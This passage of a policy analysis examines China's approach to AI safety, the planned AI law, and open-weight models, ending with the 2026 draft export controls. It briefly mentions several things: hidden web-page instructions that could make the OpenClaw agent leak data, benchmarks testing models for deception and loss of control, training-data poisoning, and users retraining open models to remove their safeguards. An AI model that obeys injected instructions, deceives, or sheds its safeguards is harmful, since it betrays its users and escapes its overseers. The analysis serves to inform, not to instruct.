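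Arcesati doubts that Xi meant alignment as AI safety researchers understand it, which is making a system's aims match those of the people it serves. "Controllable" has had several meanings in Chinese AI policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. In an essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech, human control included preserving people's own judgement and power. But Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which might mean that he worries about flaws in the models themselves.

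Her caution seems right, though Xi could want useful safeguards without sharing the researchers' theory. Monitoring and emergency plans would help with a system that had escaped its operators' control, whatever the cause. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful" change in the same forum, since leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks. She adds that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

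### Whether "safety" means political control

The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and Party language, argues that official talk of AI "safety" is largely about political control. A good deal of evidence supports this. Political security is at the centre of Xi's concept of national security, regulators kept the ideological clauses in the 2023 rules while loosening much else, and the CAC's audits focused on sensitive questions. The March 2025 rules requiring providers to label AI-generated content also concern what people see and read.

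The objection fits other official work less well. In February 2026 CAICT added a frontier safety category to its AI Safety Benchmark, covering deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. These risks have little to do with censorship. In September *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

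Both kinds of *anquan* concern often arise in a single case. OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's computer, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. The national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make it leak data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that the agent could spread misinformation.

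It is less clear how much officials care about loss of control. According to *AI Safety in China*, a major state-affiliated think tank published an AI safety report in late 2025 that accepted the risk from artificial general intelligence but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Its researchers evidently took technical risks seriously and considered the cyber risks more urgent. The ranking predates Xi's speech, and officials may have given loss of control a higher priority since then.

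Testing also lags behind the published plans. In 2025, CAICT released results only on hallucinations (false statements that a model outputs as fact) and the security of coding models. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark.

The China Media Project's objection is therefore strongest for rules that officials can enforce. Those rules specifically prohibit certain political content, while loss of control appears mainly in frameworks, benchmarks and speeches. But the objection is too narrow as an account of what Chinese experts and officials now mean by AI safety, since researchers in Shanghai who test models for deception are doing much the same work as researchers in London.

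### The promised AI law

A general AI law could turn some of these concerns into duties. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards one, as DigiChina reported that August, but the government put off the plan as it shifted its focus to growth. The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, which *AI Safety in China* interpreted as a strategy of adding AI clauses to existing laws instead of passing a new one.

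In 2026 the government changed course, at least in what it promised. The State Council's legislative agenda for the year included faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). On 31 July NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi said the agency would combine "high-quality development and high-level security" and speed up the AI law, according to TMTPost (2026). Jiang also repeated Xi's comparison, from the Shanghai speech, of AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. In September Minister of State Security Chen Yixin called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

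The clearest statement came at an NDRC press conference on 3 November 2026. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the agency's high-technology department, said China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, Caixin reports. Further laws would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and security standards and ethical norms would apply throughout a system's life. Wang gave no date. At the same event, he promised to extend AI Plus, starting with dangerous or exhausting work such as mining and emergency rescue, according to Yicai (2026).

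The NDRC, China's economic planning agency, made these announcements, so it may have a large say in the law, as it did in the 2023 rules. Other bodies are also involved. China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026) reports that Liu Taizong, a senior official at the national prosecutor's office, told a forum in Wuzhen the same week that prosecutors would work with lawmakers on an AI law.

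On 6 November, the legislature's Standing Committee ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, the Shanghai-based body that Xi had promoted in July, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The committee also voted on laws about corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, but the government had still not published a draft AI law.

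Legal scholars have proposed more specific content for the law than officials have. *AI Safety in China* reports that a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers to monitor and assess their models to prevent catastrophes from loss of control or cascading failures. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law now also argue that the law can't ignore extreme risks. If lawmakers adopted these proposals, companies would for the first time have a statutory duty to guard against loss of control. But in July, when Wang Ruomeng listed the risks that legislation should address, he named data abuse, deepfakes and privacy leaks, and made only a general promise to keep AI under human control, according to National Business Daily (2026).

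Standards are moving faster. The industry ministry had counted nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). On 24 November the market regulator said China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 cover common matters such as data governance and security, and 49 cover particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. The regulator also announced a guideline, written with several other countries, on the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and "poisoning", in which someone corrupts a model by tampering with its training data.

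## What moves the balance, and the test posed by open-weight models

The rule that development and security carry equal weight has barely changed since 2020, yet Chinese AI policy has been strict in some years and lenient in others. Singer and Sheehan proposed in July 2025 that these shifts depend on how strong China's leaders think the country's AI companies are and how well the economy is doing. In their account, leaders who feel confident about both tighten control because they think the country can withstand it. They loosen control when the technology lags and the economy is weak.

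### Four periods since 2017

| Period | Economy | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Behind, but catching up | Heavy investment, few rules |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Largely caught up | Penalties for technology companies, rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Behind again | Softer rules on generative AI |
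| "Crossroads", since early 2025 | Weak, with venture funding for AI start-ups down by almost half in early 2025 | At the frontier | Mixed |

In the first period, Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. By 2020 Chinese firms dominated the global market for facial recognition, and many in the Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States. Regulators then stopped the financial company Ant Group's share listing at the last minute and fined Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, $2.8 billion. ChatGPT ended the Party's confidence that China had caught up in November 2022, a month after Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China. DeepSeek restored that confidence in early 2025. Within months, officials in Zhejiang province were reportedly screening investors before they could meet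 DeepSeek's leaders, and some of its staff had reportedly surrendered their passports.

The theory fits this sequence well but is hard to test. Singer and Sheehan write that technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025. If so, no earlier case can show which matters more, or whether both matter. But their own figures suggest that the two sometimes diverged. Until 2020 the economy grew by about 6.5% a year while leaders thought China was behind in AI, and policy was lenient. In 2020 growth fell to 2.3% just as the crackdown began. Policy followed technological confidence both times, so growth may matter less than the theory implies.

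Neither case is conclusive. Growth of 6.5% was slow by the standards of the previous two decades, so leaders may not have felt strong. The 2020 figure reflects the first pandemic lockdowns, which leaders could treat as temporary, and the fine on Alibaba came in 2021, when growth was 8.4%. Nobody can observe leaders' confidence directly, either, and an analyst who infers it partly from how strictly they regulate will always find that the two go together.

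The year 2026 comes closer to testing whether technological confidence or economic growth matters more. In July the start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which within a day displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, a first for a Chinese model according to The Wire China. Economic growth was weak, at 4.5% in the third quarter. Beijing promised an AI law and drafted export controls on AI, though it also extended AI Plus and placed few new burdens on companies at home. If growth were decisive, Beijing should have been loosening its rules, so this suggests that technological confidence is the stronger cause. Weak growth may explain why the tightening has been mild.

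But better models are also more dangerous, so a government that considered only risk, and not its own strength, might well have started drafting rules in 2026 too.

### Credibility abroad

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group gave a different explanation in DigiChina's forum on the July conference. She argues that while Chinese models lagged, officials thought regulating applications was enough and saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, she says, China's leaders want to lead globally, and to do so they must show foreign audiences that China shares their worries. She mentions the 2025 Call for AI Red Lines, in which more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state urged the United Nations to set binding limits on AI.

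Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) supports part of this. It argues that Beijing's bid to lead AI governance would attract little support without impressive models, and notes that Kimi K3 came out just before China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

Both theories predict more attention to control as models improve, but they imply different kinds. Confidence should lead mainly to tighter control of companies and their models' output, while a wish for credibility should lead to public commitments about dangers that foreigners care about. Xi's July speech fits Lu's account better, since he spoke to an international audience about keeping AI under human control. Taking passports at DeepSeek fits Singer and Sheehan's account, because it does nothing for China's reputation. But a speech is easy to give, and Lu herself leaves open whether action will follow.

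### Why open weights are a hard case

Open-weight models force officials to choose between AI growth and security, a choice they can avoid in speeches. Much of the models' economic value comes from the fact that anyone may download, run and modify them. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, openness and performance are among the top things users consider when they choose a model. Open models also help AI Plus, because a province that wants AI in its hospitals can adapt a free model at a fraction of the cost of training one.

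Chinese companies have their own reasons to publish model weights. They have few advanced chips, so they struggle to serve users while also training their next model. Publishing the weights lets some users run the model on their own machines, which leaves the company with fewer to serve. It also brings attention, which start-ups need to attract investors and staff. Li Zixuan, a product director at the start-up Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), said that DeepSeek's success persuaded his company not to keep its flagship model closed. He added that a Chinese company has to open its models to enter the American market, because customers there won't accept a service that runs on the company's servers.

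Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, collect some evidence of how far Chinese open models have spread. Downloads of these models overtook those of American ones in 2025. Developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Singapore's national AI programme based a recent model on Qwen.

The danger is that release is irreversible. The CAC can order a company to take a chatbot offline, but nobody can recall a model file that thousands of people have copied. Once they modify it and pass it on, neither the developer nor the regulator can track it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that users can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Officials who want to prevent this must act before the release, when they know least about what the model can do.

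### Webster's threshold

Chinese officials have so far let the releases continue. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham Webster, the editor of DigiChina, points out that Beijing could have stopped DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 and did not, so officials must have found the risks acceptable. He expects them to intervene only when risks they cannot mitigate outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. He considers four things that might lead them to intervene.

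Dissent is the trigger that foreigners mention most readily, but Webster thinks it is an unlikely one. A dissident with an open model would still have to reach people through Chinese platforms, which verify identities and monitor what users write. Developers also train some political restrictions into the weights. The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Smaller models run on much less and could write a leaflet, but writing has never been the hard part of organising a protest in China.

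Cyberattacks are a more likely trigger. An American and British government evaluation found the top Chinese models significantly behind the best American ones in offensive cyber abilities, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, describes GLM 5.2 as almost as proficient as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. Both can be true, because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Webster thinks even a Mythos-level open model might not change Beijing's mind, because China is already very vulnerable to American hackers, and a weaker attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model. Such a model would matter if it were the only thing a group lacked to attack China.

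A more confident forecast in Lawfare is that Chinese regulators will eventually rein in very capable open models because hackers will use them in ways that embarrass the Party. Webster also mentions the risk to reputation, and compares the possible recriminations to those over Covid. The disagreement is mainly about how much embarrassment Beijing would accept in return for the benefits of open models.

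Webster thinks a convincing demonstration of the risk from biological or chemical weapons, preferably in a laboratory, could prompt new controls. But officials might settle for less than a ban. Developers can keep dangerous information out of the training data or train a model to refuse certain questions. Refusal training is much weaker for open models because users can train the refusals away. Filtering the training data holds up better, though it may make the model less useful to biologists doing legitimate work.

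People in Silicon Valley usually put the leading open Chinese models about six months behind the leading American ones. Chinese experts have told Webster that Americans will probably be the first to discover any unexpected dangers in advanced AI. Beijing could then block its own companies' next releases or require specific safeguards. This is reasonable, but it depends on American companies disclosing what they find and on the danger being visible early. If a problem emerges only after a year of use, Beijing will learn of it too late to block the equivalent Chinese model, which will already be on Hugging Face.

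Webster's argument is plausible partly because it is hard to contradict. Whether Beijing permits or forbids a release, one can infer from the decision that the risk was below or above the threshold. Testing the theory requires a measure of risk that doesn't depend on what officials did. The theory still gives reason to question the assumption that an authoritarian government must eventually close its models.

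### Open weights as a form of security

Webster mostly treats open release as a benefit to development and its dangers as a security concern. Sunny Cheung and Shijie Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argue that open weights also serve security. A ministry that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the system and may lose access at any time. A closed model from a Chinese company keeps the data at home and under Chinese oversight, but the company could still cut off the service. Only an organisation that holds the weights can run the model offline, test it and train it further on classified data.

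This explains why Beijing wants ministries, banks and the armed forces to have the weights, but not why everyone else should have them too. The government could require Moonshot to hand over its weights under a confidential licence, and a ministry would be just as secure as if it had downloaded them.

Cheung and Wang's stronger argument for publication is that it weakens the effect of American export controls on chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, which put it two years behind. When a company publishes its weights, Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to the model, and developers around the world improve it at no cost to China. The argument also supports Singer and Sheehan's original point, because a government that felt fully confident in its technology would have less need of outside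 help.

They also quote a Zhipu engineer who thinks publication changes little, because few people can run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and the one country that can, the United States, already has better ones. This argument holds for attacks that need enormous computing power, but it applies less well to a criminal who rents a few servers to look for flaws in a hospital's software.

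Chinese scholars have proposed a compromise. At a May 2026 roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers of control. Developers of basic and general-purpose technology would only have to file with regulators. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that affects national security would in principle stay closed or be opened only in a limited way. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may release, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

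Chen's scheme is a proposal without legal force, but by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the same logic to a general audience. Cheung and Wang take this as a sign that Beijing is converging on tiered control.

### From private meetings to draft export controls

Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that officials had met Chinese AI developers to discuss restricting exports of advanced models, both open and closed. According to CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, the Commerce Ministry convened Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and the options went as far as barring public release. Officials also raised the possibility of making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* adds that the state planning agency was involved and that nothing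 had been decided.

FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) interprets the talks as a sign of growing concern over what Chinese models can do in cyberattacks. In the DigiChina forum, Rebecca Arcesati was less sure whether officials feared the technology itself or the loss of Chinese know-how. Despite the talks, Moonshot published Kimi K3's full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

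On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026), which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in solar power and biomedicine. The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November, but a registration requirement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exports of the listed technologies must be registered with the Commerce Ministry. This applies to transferring ownership abroad, licensing a technology for use abroad and selling control of its owner to a foreign party.

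The proposed bans cover technology for generating malicious code with AI, the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents built for defence and other sensitive systems. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities, would be on the restricted list. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, exceeds the parameter threshold. But the announcement excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, so the published version of Kimi K3 would be exempt.

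Its successors would need a licence, but the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said that companies making AI technology open source would qualify for automatic licences, granted almost as soon as they applied. Foreign customers could keep using restricted models over the internet without a licence, because the technology stays in China. A company would need one to install such a model on a foreign customer's own servers. Concordia AI therefore described the controls as "not the end of open weight".

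The arrangement makes more sense as a way to keep valuable know-how from leaving through private deals, while preserving the benefits of openness, than as a way to prevent misuse. A company would face more scrutiny for installing a model at one foreign bank than for giving the same weights to the whole world. The rest of the list supports this reading. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it includes designs for three-dimensional AI chips and flash memory, and quotes a professor who wants to stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" Chinese technology. Misuse does seem to be the concern with malicious code, since the spokesperson warned that attackers could use it against critical infrastructure. The answer to Arcesati's question is therefore probably that officials fear both, but are mostly protecting know-how in the case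 of general-purpose models.

The draft fits Webster's theory. Officials chose to ban a narrow set of dangerous tools and left the release of general models open, as one would expect if they thought most of the risk was still tolerable. The automatic licences are also good evidence for Cheung and Wang's claim that Beijing sees open release as an asset. Their forecast of tiered control was partly right, since the draft separates banned, restricted and free technology. The draft is much gentler than Chen's proposal, which would require a security assessment for frontier models, but a licensing system would make it easier for officials to add one later.

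Singer and Sheehan's theory explains the timing of the controls better than their content. The controls arrived when Chinese models were strong, but they contain little about ideology and restrict what leaves China more than what companies do at home. Lu can cite the spokesperson's remarks about keeping AI under human control and the promise of easier exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, though that promise also has an obvious commercial and diplomatic use.

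Foreign governments can also change the calculation. In October Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's Commerce Ministry replied on 20 October that the country places "equal emphasis on development and security" and accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). If other governments follow Washington, Chinese companies will gain fewer customers from each release, and Beijing will have less reason to tolerate the risks.
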